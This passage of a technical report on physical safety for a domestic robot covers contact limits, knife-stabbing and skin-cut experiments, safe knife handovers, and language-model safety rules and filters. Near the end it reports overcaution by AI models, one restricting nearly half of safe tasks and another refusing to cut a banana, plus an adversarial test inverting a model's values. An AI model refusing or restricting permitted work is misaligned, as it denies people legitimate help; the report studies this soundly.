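The formula uses a force limit, but DGUV also requires contact to stay within a pressure limit. Zanella and colleagues say the published force limits assume a contact area of at most 1 cm². They argue that a robot with a contact area of 2 cm² could therefore move twice as fast.

This argument does not fit the published limits. If the force limit were the pressure limit multiplied by 1 cm², it would be between 190 and 300 N for the hand, but it is 140 N. The two sets of limits come from different research, and the force limit still applies when the contact area is larger. On the back of the weaker hand, an evenly loaded contact reaches both limits at 0.74 cm². Below that size, doubling the area doubles the permitted force, and also the permitted speed if the stiffness stays the same. Above it, a larger area does not raise the permitted force. Lucas and colleagues found that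 a wider tip can hurt at a lower force, which is another reason for caution.

Small contact areas are the greater concern because the pressure limit can allow much less force than the force limit does. If a gripper corner with an area of 0.1 cm² hits the back of a free hand, the short-impact pressure limit of 380 N/cm² allows only 38 N. With the same stiffness, the speed limit falls from 1.37 to 0.19 m/s. An engineer who checked only the force limit would let the gripper move at about seven times the permitted speed.

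### What the model leaves out

Like the force limits behind it, the formula applies only to blunt surfaces, and edged objects need limits that account for their shape. The formula also treats every collision as a head-on push. *SafePR* (2025), which studies collisions with a parallel robot (one whose platform is held by several arms), fitted a similar straight-line relation between speed and force using only perpendicular contacts, excluding angled and rubbing ones. A gripper that scrapes along a forearm could tear fragile skin without exceeding the force limit.

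The formula uses the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other. If the woman reaches towards the robot at 1 m/s, the limit of 1.37 m/s for a free hand leaves the robot only 0.37 m/s. If she walks into a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s, the model predicts a force of about 650 N on her chest, more than twice the limit. No limit on the robot's speed can prevent that, but padding the arm or moving it out of her way might. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* points out that one published method for limiting speed assumes that the person stands still.

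The most serious omission is probably the robot's motors, because the derivation assumed that nothing pushes on the two masses from outside. *Modeling the Contact Force in Constrained Human–Robot Collisions* (Herbster, Behrens and Elkmann, 2023) describes how the controller of a robot that has pinned a body part treats the resistance as an error and pushes harder to hold its speed. Once the force passes a set threshold, the robot brakes, and the distance it travels while braking determines the peak force. With a stiffness of 75 N/mm, each extra millimetre adds 75 N to the force on a trapped hand. At 0.18 m/s, the arm covers that millimetre in less than 6 ms.

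Svarny and colleagues measured this effect in 2,250 collisions. They estimated the robot's mass from its speed before impact and the impulse up to the peak force. In some clamped collisions, the UR10e behaved as if its mass were 60 kg, although its calculated effective mass was 12.5 kg. They suspect that the robot's dynamics and controller account for the difference. The peak force also depended on how the robot stopped. In clamped collisions at the robot's least restrictive safety setting, a soft cover alone reduced the peak force by an average of 6%. When sensors in the cover triggered an emergency stop, the reduction was 56%. The arm then stayed in place and kept pressing, but with less than 140 N.

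In free collisions, the formula can overestimate the force. Svarny and colleagues drove a 255 kg industrial robot into a 5.3 kg sliding mass at up to 0.6 m/s. The formula predicts about 370 N at the top speed, but the measured force never exceeded 280 N. This overestimate provides a safety margin, but there is none in the clamped collisions where the formula underestimates the force.

In *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration*, Byner, Clever and colleagues (2022) propose a model in which the permitted speed also depends on how sensitively the robot detects a collision. They checked it against measurements on an ABB robot. Their model seems a better basis for clamped contact than the original formula, but to use it, the engineer needs to know how the particular robot detects contact.

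Finally, the model covers the collision only up to the peak force, and the person may be harmed afterwards. A free hand struck at 1.37 m/s is moving at 1.27 m/s when the force peaks, and it may then hit the edge of the table or a hot pan. A blow to the chest at the permitted 0.69 m/s would set the woman's torso moving at only 0.11 m/s by the peak. A steady adult would hardly notice this, but someone with poor balance might fall. A 60 kg body releases 410 J when it topples, more than 250 times the energy that the limit allows the chest to absorb.

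## Sharp objects and how to hand them over

ISO's force limits, and the speed limits that follow from them, are valid only for contact with blunt surfaces. Under those limits, an arm with an effective mass of 8 kg is allowed to hit a free hand at 1.37 m/s. If the gripper held a bread knife, the same movement could cause a deep wound.

The main difference is the contact area A, because damage depends on how much energy E each patch of skin has to absorb:

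u = E / A

In that collision, the tissue of the hand absorbs about 0.5 J. A padded surface touching 5 cm² of skin spreads that energy out to 0.1 J/cm², which is below the 0.18 J/cm² that ISO's draft report on machinery gives for the mildest group of impacts. A metal corner touching 1 mm² concentrates the same energy to 50 J/cm², 500 times as much.

Tissue under a blunt load also compresses and springs back unless the load is enough to bruise or break something, whereas a blade needs little extra force to go deeper once it has cut the skin. Forensic pathologists describe the force needed to push a knife through skin and soft tissue as mild, and reserve "severe" for dense bone such as the spine. The danger to life depends on how deep the blade goes and which organs it hits.

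Pain thresholds don't help set limits for sharp objects, because a blade may already have cut a volunteer by the time he presses the button to report pain. Researchers have therefore tested sharp tools mostly on silicone and dead animals.

### DLR's stabbing tests

The DLR team that ran the robot crash tests later studied sharp tools. The first results on biological tissue appeared in a workshop paper, *Evaluation of Collision Detection and Reaction for a Human-Friendly Robot* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2008). *Soft-tissue injury in robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2010) and *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2011) gave fuller accounts.

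The researchers used a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a steak knife, a pair of scissors and a screwdriver, all as sharp as when they bought them. They glued each tool into a rigid mounting so that a flexing handle would not soften the stab. According to *Researchers study knife-wielding robots* (2010), a PhysOrg news report, the robot was DLR's 14 kg lightweight arm, which has a torque sensor in every joint. Those sensors let the arm detect a collision without a camera or a special skin.

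In the first tests, the arm pushed the kitchen knife toward a point 80 mm inside a block of fairly firm silicone. It moved at 0.25 m/s, the speed ISO then recommended for collaborative robots. With collision detection switched off, the knife went in 35 mm and the force reached 220 N.

That result shows why a low speed is not enough. If the force rose evenly with depth, driving the knife in took about 3.9 J (½ × 220 N × 0.035 m). Even if all 14 kg of the arm had been moving at 0.25 m/s, it would have carried only 0.44 J. The motors must have supplied most of the energy by continuing to push towards the target. A limit on the arm's kinetic energy before contact would not have prevented the stab.

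The team then tried the tools on a leg of pork. PhysOrg reports that with detection off, the robot arm made deep wounds, some of which could have killed a person. With detection on, the wounds were shallower, and sometimes the tool did not break the skin. Sami Haddadin, who led the research, also offered his own arm as a target, but only with detection on.

Robotiq's *Are you still doubting collaborative robots safety*, a blog post by a maker of robot grippers, describes a video of the tests and gives the stabbing speed as 0.64 m/s. In slicing movements, the kitchen knife and the scalpel both cut deep without detection, but neither got through the surface with it. The post differs from other accounts on which robot and tissue the team used, so its details deserve some caution.

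### Why a robot can limit a stab but not soften a blow

The force of a blunt blow to a hand that is free to move peaks within a few milliseconds, too soon for the robot arm to react. A knife moving at 0.25 m/s takes 140 ms to travel 35 mm, which is long enough for the robot arm to detect the resistance and stop.

Haddadin and colleagues note that control can do almost nothing about free blunt impacts, but these are rarely life-threatening at speeds up to 2 m/s. Stabs can kill, but they happen slowly enough for control to reduce the injury.

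The advantage shrinks quickly as the robot speeds up. With the brakes assumed earlier for the distance rule (3.3 m/s²), an arm needs about 9 mm to stop from 0.25 m/s and 150 mm from 1 m/s, plus the distance it travels before it reacts. The resistance of the flesh also slows the arm, but this helps little because skin on the back of the hand is only about 2.3 mm thick, and a knife at 0.25 m/s covers that distance in 9 ms. Skin dents before it gives way, which allows a little more time. Still, a specification should rely on detection to make a wound shallower, not to prevent one.

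The force that triggers the stop also has to suit the tool. A kitchen knife can enter flesh with less force than a person can apply by leaning on the arm, so the trigger force has to be lower when the robot picks up a knife. The robot also should not offer its arm for support while holding one.

PhysOrg reports that the DLR researchers had reservations about ever training robots to use knives in the home. Their results justify some of that reluctance, because all the protection depended on a detector that somebody could switch off.

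### Cuts in pigs' feet

The DLR tests used real tools but covered few combinations of mass and speed. A group at the Technical University of Munich has since run more than 2,000 impacts with standard metal shapes, mostly on pigs' feet, to find out which combinations break the skin.

The group uses three aluminium shapes. The wedge is a prism with a 90° edge, and the sheet is a plate about 1.5 mm thick. The third shape, which the researchers call an "edge", is the corner of a tetrahedron and so acts more like a point. This report calls it a corner to avoid confusion with the edge of a blade.

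In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) began with the worst case, a finger that cannot move away. They dropped weights of up to 8 kg onto pigs' dew claws, the small toes at the back of the foot, at speeds of 0.2 to 2 m/s. They made 351 such impacts and another 117 on chicken drumsticks.

Force predicted injury poorly. The corner cut pig skin at an average of 496 N, but with a standard deviation of 391 N, and many impacts in the same range only dented it. Chicken skin, which is thinner, gave way at an average of 78 N. Pig skin may also be tougher than living human skin because slaughterhouses treat it with heat. The skin on an 85-year-old's forearm could well be closer to chicken skin than to pig skin, which is a reason to treat the pig results as upper limits for her.

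The researchers then tested their data on a robot. They chose a posture that gave the arm an effective mass of only 1.5 kg and drove a Phillips screwdriver at 0.1 m/s into claws tied against a wooden wall. Sixteen of 19 attempts hit the bone, and eight left a dent, but none broke the skin. A circuit breadboard driven at 0.2 m/s left a dent in all 13 trials but made no cuts.

These impacts were very gentle. The screwdriver test involved less than 0.01 J, at a speed of 0.1 m/s. Kirschner and colleagues suggest that contact at up to 0.5 m/s could also avoid open wounds, or even 1 m/s with a light enough robot. In their next article, they interpret the same data less optimistically, noting that speeds of 0.25 m/s and above easily caused cuts when the claw was fixed. The two statements are compatible only if the faster robot is very light.

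In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) mounted the foot on a freely swinging pendulum that represented a person's arm. A second pendulum, with an effective mass of about 3 to 9 kg, represented the robot and struck the foot head-on. The table gives the share of impacts that cut the skin. The first figure in each cell is for an arm of 2.6 kg (hand and forearm), and the second is for one of 6.4 kg (closer to a whole arm).

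| Shape | Below 0.5 m/s | Below 1 m/s | Up to 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 0% / 0% | 0% / 8.3% | 19.8% / 31.8% |
| Sheet | 0% / 0% | 6.3% / 6.3% | 40.6% / 39.6% |
| Corner | 0% / 16.7% | 25.0% / 31.7% | 54.2% / 62.7% |

The researchers conclude that injuries are unlikely below 0.5 m/s. That conclusion is reasonable for the wedge and the sheet, but the corner cut the heavier arm in one of six slow impacts. The slow impacts were also less well controlled than the others. The pendulum averaged 0.34 m/s against a target of 0.25 m/s.

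Fingers were more vulnerable than the back of the hand. The researchers estimate that a robot able to tell which it was about to hit could in theory move up to eight times as fast near the back of the hand, if dents in the skin are acceptable. This would help little in a handover, because a person reaching for a knife leads with her fingers. The tests also used dead tissue, which cannot show whether a dent would have become a bruise.

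### Glancing and head-on impacts

In February 2026, Kirschner and colleagues reported another 1,080 trials with free-swinging feet. This time the metal met the skin at 45° or 70°, where 90° would be head-on, and then slid along it. Cuts, abrasions or tendon injuries occurred in 11% of the impacts at 45° and 19% of those at 70°. The impacts at 70° caused about three times as many cuts (80 against 27) but fewer abrasions (19 against 31).

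A head-on impact is worse because all of the motion is directed into the skin. At an angle α to the skin, only a fraction sin α of the speed is directed inwards. Energy depends on the square of speed, so the share of energy directed into the skin is sin²α, which is 50% at 45° and 88% at 70°. Kirschner and colleagues report that the skin withstood more than twice as much energy from glancing impacts as from head-on ones before it broke, a larger difference than this geometry predicts for 70°. Sliding may spread the remaining energy along a strip of skin.

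The results give an energy threshold E for each shape, and the speed limit for a robot of effective mass m is v = √(2E/m).

| Shape | No open skin injury below | Speed for a 3 kg robot | Speed for an 8 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.78 J | 0.72 m/s | 0.44 m/s |
| Sheet | 1.10 J | 0.86 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| Wedge | 2.68 J | 1.34 m/s | 0.82 m/s |

With an exposed corner on its gripper, the 8 kg arm would have to slow from 1.37 to 0.44 m/s near a free hand. That is still too fast for a head-on impact, where the comparison suggests the threshold is less than half as high. If so, the arm would have to stay below about 0.31 m/s. The specification should use the head-on figure because a robot cannot control the angle at which someone's hand will meet it.

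The 0.78 J threshold for the corner is uncertain. It is near the bottom of the tested range, since the gentlest setting, 1.43 kg at 1 m/s, involved about 0.7 J. A few cuts occurred even at the lowest settings, so the true threshold may be lower. Kirschner and colleagues ask for further tests at lower energies. They also describe their thresholds as 5th percentiles, so some injuries can be expected below them.

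However, many harder impacts did no damage. Across all three shapes, half of the 70° impacts that left no wound had more than 4.7 J. The thresholds are cautious for a typical impact but slightly too high for an unlucky one. That is roughly appropriate for a safety limit on minor cuts, but it would be far too lax for anything that could blind someone.

The thresholds do not apply to a hand trapped against a worktop, because the foot in the tests could always swing away. In the head-on tests, a free foot withstood more than twice the mass and speed that cut a fixed one. The pendulum also had no motor. A robot that keeps pushing can add far more energy after contact, as happened with DLR's kitchen knife, so an energy limit has to come with a force at which the robot stops pushing.

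Most importantly, none of the three shapes is a knife. They have 90° angles, and the angle of a kitchen blade is many times narrower. Sliding made the metal shapes less dangerous, but it makes a blade cut better. The thresholds are useful for the corners of grippers, circuit boards and sheet metal, but there is no evidence for applying them to knives.

### Offering the handle

Since no experiment supports a contact limit for a bread knife's edge, the specification should forbid any contact between the edge and the woman. It can still permit her to touch the handle and the gripper, under the ordinary limits for blunt contact. The rules for a handover then mostly concern where the blade is and who is holding the knife.

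Neither the DLR team nor the Munich team tested handovers. The figures below are worked examples based on mechanics and an ordinary knife that weighs 150 g and has a 20 cm blade. A developer would have to check them in trials with a blunt replica.

A robot that has just used a knife is probably holding it by the handle, with the blade pointing outward. To offer the handle, it has to put the knife down and pick it up again by the flat sides of the blade, right next to the handle. On a 20 cm blade, gripper fingers 3 cm wide and deep enough to enclose the edge would cover the 3 cm nearest the handle. If the person taking the knife reaches too far, they would touch the gripper first, with the other 17 cm of blade beyond it.

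Scissors need a similar grip. The robot holds them by the closed blades with the finger loops towards her. It has to grip both blades, or they could swing open when she pulls.

The robot should finish turning the knife before the knife comes within the recipient's reach. If the wrist turns at 90° per second, a blade tip 20 cm from the axis moves at 0.31 m/s, even if the centre of the gripper stays still. A speed limit that applied only to the centre of the gripper would not restrict this movement.

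When a robot brings someone a knife, it carries the knife handle first, with the tip pointing back. If the person changes their mind and the robot backs away, the tip moves toward anyone standing behind the robot. The robot therefore has to check that space too, or put the knife down before it retreats.

Pointing the blade away from her also protects her when the robot stands still. ISO's figures put the mass of her hand and forearm at about 2.6 kg. If she reaches out at 0.94 m/s and hits a fixed metal corner, the impact energy is about 1.1 J, already above the 0.78 J threshold.

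### Predicting her reach and choosing where to stop

The robot should stop to one side of the recipient's face and chest, where she can take the handle without leaning or getting up. It should be stationary before her hand arrives, so it has to estimate where her hand is going.

A common model of reaching assumes that people move their hands as smoothly as possible. For a reach of length D that takes time T, the hand's position after time t is

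x = D (10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵), where τ = t/T

In this model, the hand is fastest exactly halfway, at 1.875 D/T. Once the robot detects that the hand has stopped speeding up, it can predict that the hand will travel about as far as it already has. For a 40 cm reach that takes 0.8 s, the peak speed is 0.94 m/s and occurs 0.4 s before the hand arrives.

If the camera and software take 0.2 s to register the peak, the robot has 0.2 s left to stop. With the same brakes as before, it can stop from 0.44 m/s in 0.13 s, but from 1 m/s it would need 0.3 s and would still be moving when she touched the handle. This is a reason to approach slowly, in addition to the energy thresholds.

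The model describes a confident, uninterrupted movement. Someone with a tremor or poor eyesight may pause halfway, correct her aim and start again, and the robot would misjudge where her hand was going. The safest use of a prediction is therefore to make the robot stop earlier. The robot should not use it to steer the knife towards where it expects her hand to be.

The measured position of the hand also has errors. In Bricher and Müller's tests, camera measurements of the distance to body parts were off by up to about 15 cm at close range. A hand moving at 0.94 m/s also travels 19 cm during a delay of 0.2 s. Together these come to 34 cm, so the robot should have stopped by the time its camera measures her hand at about 35 cm from the knife, leaving her to reach the rest of the way.

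### When to let go

If the robot lets go too early, the knife falls. A 150 g knife falling from a table 75 cm high hits the floor or a slippered foot with about 1.1 J of energy.

Letting go too late causes a different accident, because the person taking the knife is pulling hard when it comes free. Suppose the gripper opens only when she pulls with 20 N, and she takes a tenth of a second to stop pulling. By then her hand and the knife are moving at about 0.7 m/s, with the whole blade exposed. If the gripper opens at 5 N, they reach only about 0.2 m/s.

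A pull alone is weak evidence that she has hold of the knife, because a bump against the arm can produce a similar force. Considering the stage of the task helps, but for a knife it makes sense to require more evidence. The robot could wait until the camera shows her fingers closed around the handle, the gripper no longer carries the knife's weight of about 1.5 N, and she has been pulling gently for, say, a fifth of a second. Each extra check makes an accidental release less likely but makes her more likely to tug harder, so a developer would have to tune the delay in trials.

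A robot holding a blade should also respond to a fault differently from one with a blunt gripper. An arm that traps someone's hand should move away, but if a person's fingers have closed around the blade, pulling back would draw the edge through them. The robot should hold still, tell the person to let go, and keep its grip even if the power fails, which a spring-closed gripper can do.

### Which conditions concern force

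A specification for this handover could contain the following conditions.

| Condition | Concerns | Example for the bread knife |
|---|---|---|
| She is expecting the knife | Readiness | She has asked for it, is looking at it and has a free hand |
| Nobody else is within reach | Readiness | No child or visitor near the robot or behind it |
| The handle faces her and the gripper covers the nearest part of the edge | Orientation | Checked before the robot enters her reach |
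| The blade does not swing near her | Orientation | No wrist rotation within her reach |
| The robot stops before her hand arrives | Timing | Stationary when her hand is 35 cm away |
| The robot lets go only when she has hold of the knife | Timing and force | Handle grasped, weight transferred, steady pull for 0.2 s |
| She does not have to tug | Force | Gripper opens at a pull of about 5 N |
| The robot does not press on her hand | Force | Ordinary limits for blunt contact, reduced for frailty |

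Only three of the eight conditions concern force, and a robot could meet all three while offering her the knife blade first. A force sensor in the wrist cannot check the other five, which require a camera that can find the handle, the edge and her fingers, and some way to tell that she wants the knife.

Readiness is the hardest to define. An outstretched hand may mean "give it to me" or "wait". If the robot asks and the recipient nods, it has reasonable evidence that she is ready, but someone with dementia may nod and then forget what is coming. In that case, the specification might require a carer's approval or rule out knives altogether. If the recipient doesn't take the handle within ten seconds or so, the robot should put the knife down.

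For many people, putting the knife down is a better plan from the start than handing it over. The robot lays it on the table with the handle towards the person, moves back, and lets them pick it up. This takes a few seconds longer, but the robot doesn't have to predict the person's reach or decide when to let go. The knife's orientation still matters, and so do the other objects on the table.

This plan fails if she is in bed, cannot see the knife well or cannot pick up a thin object from a flat surface. A blade guard would help in those cases. It fits ISO's preference for removing hazards through design, since a closed plastic sleeve makes the knife blunt while it is on. She would need enough strength and dexterity to pull the sleeve off, but cutting bread requires much the same.

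## Hazards that depend on what things are

A sleeve makes a knife safe by covering its edge, where the danger lies, but many dangers do not depend on shape. Suppose the robot carries a cup across the breakfast table and passes 20 cm above the woman's laptop. A jolt could ruin the laptop if the cup is full of tea, but little can go wrong if the cup is empty, even though the robot's path, speed and every distance are the same.

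The full cup is a semantic hazard, a danger that depends on what an object or situation is, not only on positions and distances. Contact limits do not prevent such hazards either. A pan straight from the hob can burn the woman's skin at a force she would hardly feel, and a robot can hand her the wrong medicine without exceeding any force limit.

| Movement | Harmless | Dangerous | What could reveal the difference |
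|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a cup over a laptop | The cup is empty | The cup is full | Its weight, since 250 ml of tea adds about 2.5 N |
| Offering someone a pan | The pan is cold | The pan has just come off the hob | A temperature sensor |
| Handing over a pill | The woman takes it, as her doctor prescribed | Her grandson takes it | Recognising the person and checking the prescription |
| Putting a pot in the microwave | The pot is ceramic | The pot is metal | Recognising the material |

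*LEASH* (2026) includes similar test scenes for robots controlled by AI. In one, the instruction is to put the item on the left into the water on the right, and the item is a phone. In another, the robot has to put a lit candle into a wastebasket full of paper.

A hazard often comes from combining two objects, neither of which is dangerous alone. In a kitchen with 100 objects, there are 9,900 possible pairings of one object carried over another, too many for an engineer to assess by hand. Language models contain much of the everyday knowledge needed to judge these pairings, so researchers have tried to use them as a source of safety rules.

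### AutoRT's written rules

An early attempt was AutoRT, a Google DeepMind system that sent robots around offices to collect training data. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes seven months of operation in four buildings, with more than 20 robots running at once. A vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text, described what a robot's camera showed. A language model then proposed tasks and, given a second prompt, rejected the unsuitable ones.

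Both prompts contained a list of rules that the researchers called a robot constitution. Its safety rules forbade tasks involving "humans, animals or living things". They also forbade handling anything sharp, such as a knife, or electrical, such as a computer.

This blanket avoidance, expressed in words, suited robots whose work never required touching anyone, but would not suit the breakfast robot. The rules also named individual objects, not combinations of them. Carrying a full cup over a laptop arguably breaks none of the rules, because the robot never handles the laptop. The researchers did not apply the rules literally. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the robot agrees to water a plant, which is a living thing.

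In ordinary scenes, 31 of 259 proposed tasks were unsafe or impractical, and the second prompt caught 17 of them. The researchers then set up five scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. Without the rules or the second prompt, only 18% of the tasks proposed for these scenes were acceptable. The figure rose to 70% with the rules in the first prompt. With the rules in both prompts, 83% of the tasks left after the second prompt's check were acceptable.

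Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not follow its prompt. Their robots also paused when the force on a joint passed a threshold, and a person watched them and could press an emergency stop. Staff removed dangerous objects in advance, which would be difficult in someone's kitchen.

### Hospital reports turned into questions

A Google DeepMind team that included two of AutoRT's developers later built the ASIMOV benchmark to test this kind of judgement. It measures how often a model agrees with people about which instructions a robot or person should not carry out. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the benchmark, defines semantic safety as the many common-sense constraints that are hard to list in full, such as keeping a soft toy off a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut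 allergy.

Some questions are based on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote each report as a situation described by the injured person, then wrote actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one question, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline and the instruction is to forget the guard. To make a question harder, the model could add a detail intended to reverse the correct answer.

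Other questions start from ordinary pictures of homes and offices, taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. A vision-language model suggests something dangerous to add, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator adds it. The vision-language model then writes several contexts for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table. People then vote on which instructions are undesirable.

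The model also writes a rule against each bad outcome, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Software combines these rules into a list, leaving out any that repeat or conflict with earlier ones. A language model then invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong answer and amends the rule to cover it. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which could prevent a surgical robot from making a life-saving cut. The amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

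The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people. In the adversarial test, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey any rules it had.

| Rules in the prompt | Normal test | Adversarial test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines based on the idea of a good person, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
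| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best alignment rate, 84.3%, is an average of two different tests. In normal use, the 128 rules reduced disagreements only from about one in six to one in eight. Part of that gain may come from the wording of the question, which was vaguer for the model without rules. The rules made far more difference when someone had tampered with the model's values.

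The winning list is about 298,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues value written rules partly because people can read and edit them, but few households would read a list that long. The rules are also hard to test. One generated list requires the robot to move "slowly and predictably" near people but gives no speed. In a live demonstration, a model with generated rules objected to cutting a banana because it classed the banana as fragile. The researchers say their rules are for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees.

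### Limits that depend on the robot's body

Whether an instruction is safe can also depend on the robot. A two-armed robot may be able to lift a 15 kg box that would overload either arm alone. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, added such cases to the second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts:

- **Text:** 319 scenarios based on hospital reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model names the likeliest injury and its severity, then judges whether a proposed action would help.
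- **Video:** 287 short generated clips, about a third of which show a realistic injury. The model has to identify the last moment at which someone could have prevented it.
- **Images with constraints:** 164 pictures, each paired with a limit on the robot or its task. For example, each arm can carry 10 kg, heavier objects need both arms, and nothing may exceed 20 kg. The model points to the objects the robot can handle, and one point on a forbidden object counts as a violation.

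On text, the best models of September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. Judging the effect of an action was harder, and the top score was 74%. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks on video than on text, and GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate. In the image test, models broke the stated constraint in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often because they misjudged what the gripper could hold.

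So the models had a lot of knowledge about danger but often failed to apply it to what the camera showed. Some of this was due to too little training. After Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 examples, it had the lowest violation rate of all the models.

Training helps less when the image does not show the hazard. The benchmark's heat constraints rely on visible signs such as steam or frost, but a dry iron pan at 200 °C may show no such sign. A specification for a kitchen robot should therefore require a temperature sensor, even if the model improves.

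### Scores for newer models

Those models are now more than a year old. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 1,092 tasks that used a single image and 540 that used a sequence of images. The single-image tasks share 351 pictures, most of which appear with several instructions. The model could proceed, refuse, ask for clarification or proceed under stated constraints. In the sequences, it could also recover from a failure or call for a person. Proceeding under constraints matters most for permitted contact, because it covers instructions such as handing over the knife with the handle first.

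To pass, a model had to choose the right response, explain the danger and propose a workable next step. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.1% of single-image tasks and 61.5% of sequence tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 55.8% and 57.2%. These scores cannot be compared with the ASIMOV results, because this test is different and requires more of the model.

The errors were mostly on the cautious side. In the single-image tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 never agreed to a harmful request and omitted a necessary precaution in only 4.6% of cases, but it placed some restriction on 49.2% of the safe tasks. A robot that relied on it would seldom carry tea over a laptop without a precaution, but it might unnecessarily restrict nearly half of its safe tasks.

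In sequences that called for constraints, GPT-6 Astra's proposed handling failed 27.1% of the time even when it had identified the risk and chosen the right response. This is a reason to let separate software turn the model's judgement into limits on the robot's movement.

Better recognition does not by itself lead to permitted contact. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's newer robotics model outperforms its predecessor at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. But the humanoid in its example still relies on blanket avoidance, halting when a person is near and resuming work once the area is clear.

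### From an answer to a forbidden zone

A safety filter is software that checks each command to the robot and changes any that would break a safety rule. Most filters use shapes and distances that an engineer defined in advance. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter that gets some of its limits from a language model.

The software builds a three-dimensional map from 50 to 200 images with depth information and labels each object in it. It then queries OpenAI's GPT-4o about one object at a time. For example, it asks whether it is unsafe for a robot holding a cup of water to move the cup above, under or around a laptop. The software asks about 12 such relations, repeating each query and taking the majority answer. It also asks whether the robot should take extra care near the object and whether the robot may rotate what it is holding.

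For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers are "above", "caution" and "constrained rotation". To enforce the first, the software copies the points that make up the laptop and moves the copies up beyond the robot's reach. It then fits a smooth surface around both sets of points, which creates a forbidden column over the laptop. A function g(x) describes the column, where x is the position of the gripper. Its value is below 1 inside the column, exactly 1 on the surface and above 1 outside. The gripper therefore has to keep

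h(x) = g(x) − 1 ≥ 0

The answer "caution" affects how quickly the gripper may approach the column. In one demonstration, the limit was

−dh/dt ≤ c h²

with c equal to 1 normally and ¼ with caution. As the gripper nears the column, h approaches zero and so does the permitted approach speed. At any given distance, caution cuts that speed to a quarter. Engineers call this kind of limit a control barrier function.

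The filter treats rotation less strictly. It penalises tilting the cup but does not forbid it, because a strict limit might leave no permissible command. In the tests, the penalty reduced the median rotation speed by 75%, so the cup could still tilt.

About 45 times a second, the filter takes the command from a human operator or a learned model and finds the closest command that satisfies the limits. A dry sponge creates no off-limits column above the laptop, so the robot may carry it straight over.

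The researchers tested the language model on more than 50 constraints with known answers. It found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. Unnecessary limits are safer than missing ones, though they waste time. The figures may be optimistic because the researchers kept adjusting the prompt until the answers were accurate enough, apparently using the same data.

People then steered a Franka arm around tabletop scenes. With a cup of water among books, the arm was breaking a limit 70% of the time without a filter and 65% of the time with one that prevented only collisions. With the semantic filter, it broke no limits in any of 40 runs. This result measures only whether the arm obeyed the limits in the software, not whether those limits were the right ones. If the software labelled a full cup as "cup", it might create no column. The scenes were also static, whereas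 people at breakfast keep moving things.

### Filters that follow spoken or written requests

Brunke and colleagues' software chooses what to ask, whereas *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) lets the user state the rule, for a robot that drives around but does not handle objects. GPT-4o turns an instruction such as "Don't go under the standing desk" into a short form with fields for the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed.

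The model filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and output a request for clarification in the other eight. Vague requests become a combination of distance and speed limits. A request such as "Be extra careful near stairs" can mean that the robot must either stay outside the buffer or keep below the speed cap. The filter simulates many short movements, finds the smallest safety margin along each, and corrects a command whose margin is too small.

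In simulation, the robot obeyed the instruction in 93 to 100% of runs, depending on the type of rule. With a filter that prevented only collisions, it obeyed in 0 to 80%. When requests were vague, the robot always obeyed but reached its destination in only 60% of runs and ran out of time in the rest. The simulations assumed perfect sensing. In a cluttered office, a real robot also avoided the space under a desk. Feng and colleagues note that their method gives no formal guarantee, because it samples possible movements and looks only a short way ahead.

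Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) removed the form in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*. They trained a single network to evaluate a proposed movement directly from camera images, the robot's state and a written constraint. The network estimates how small the safety margin will become if the robot makes that movement and then acts as safely as it can. If the estimate is too low, the filter searches for a similar movement with a higher estimate. The filter builds on part of π0.5, the vision-language-action model from the bathing experiment.

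One network can handle several constraints without an engineer writing code for each. In simulated tests with camera images, the network made the robot safer but much less useful.

| Task | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, with filter | Success, no filter | Success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block | 76% | 46% | 100% | 40% |
| Wiping a surface | 84% | 72% | 62% | 6% |

Poor vision is not the only cause. When the filter received the exact positions of all objects, success in the block task rose to 60%, but collisions stayed at 46%.

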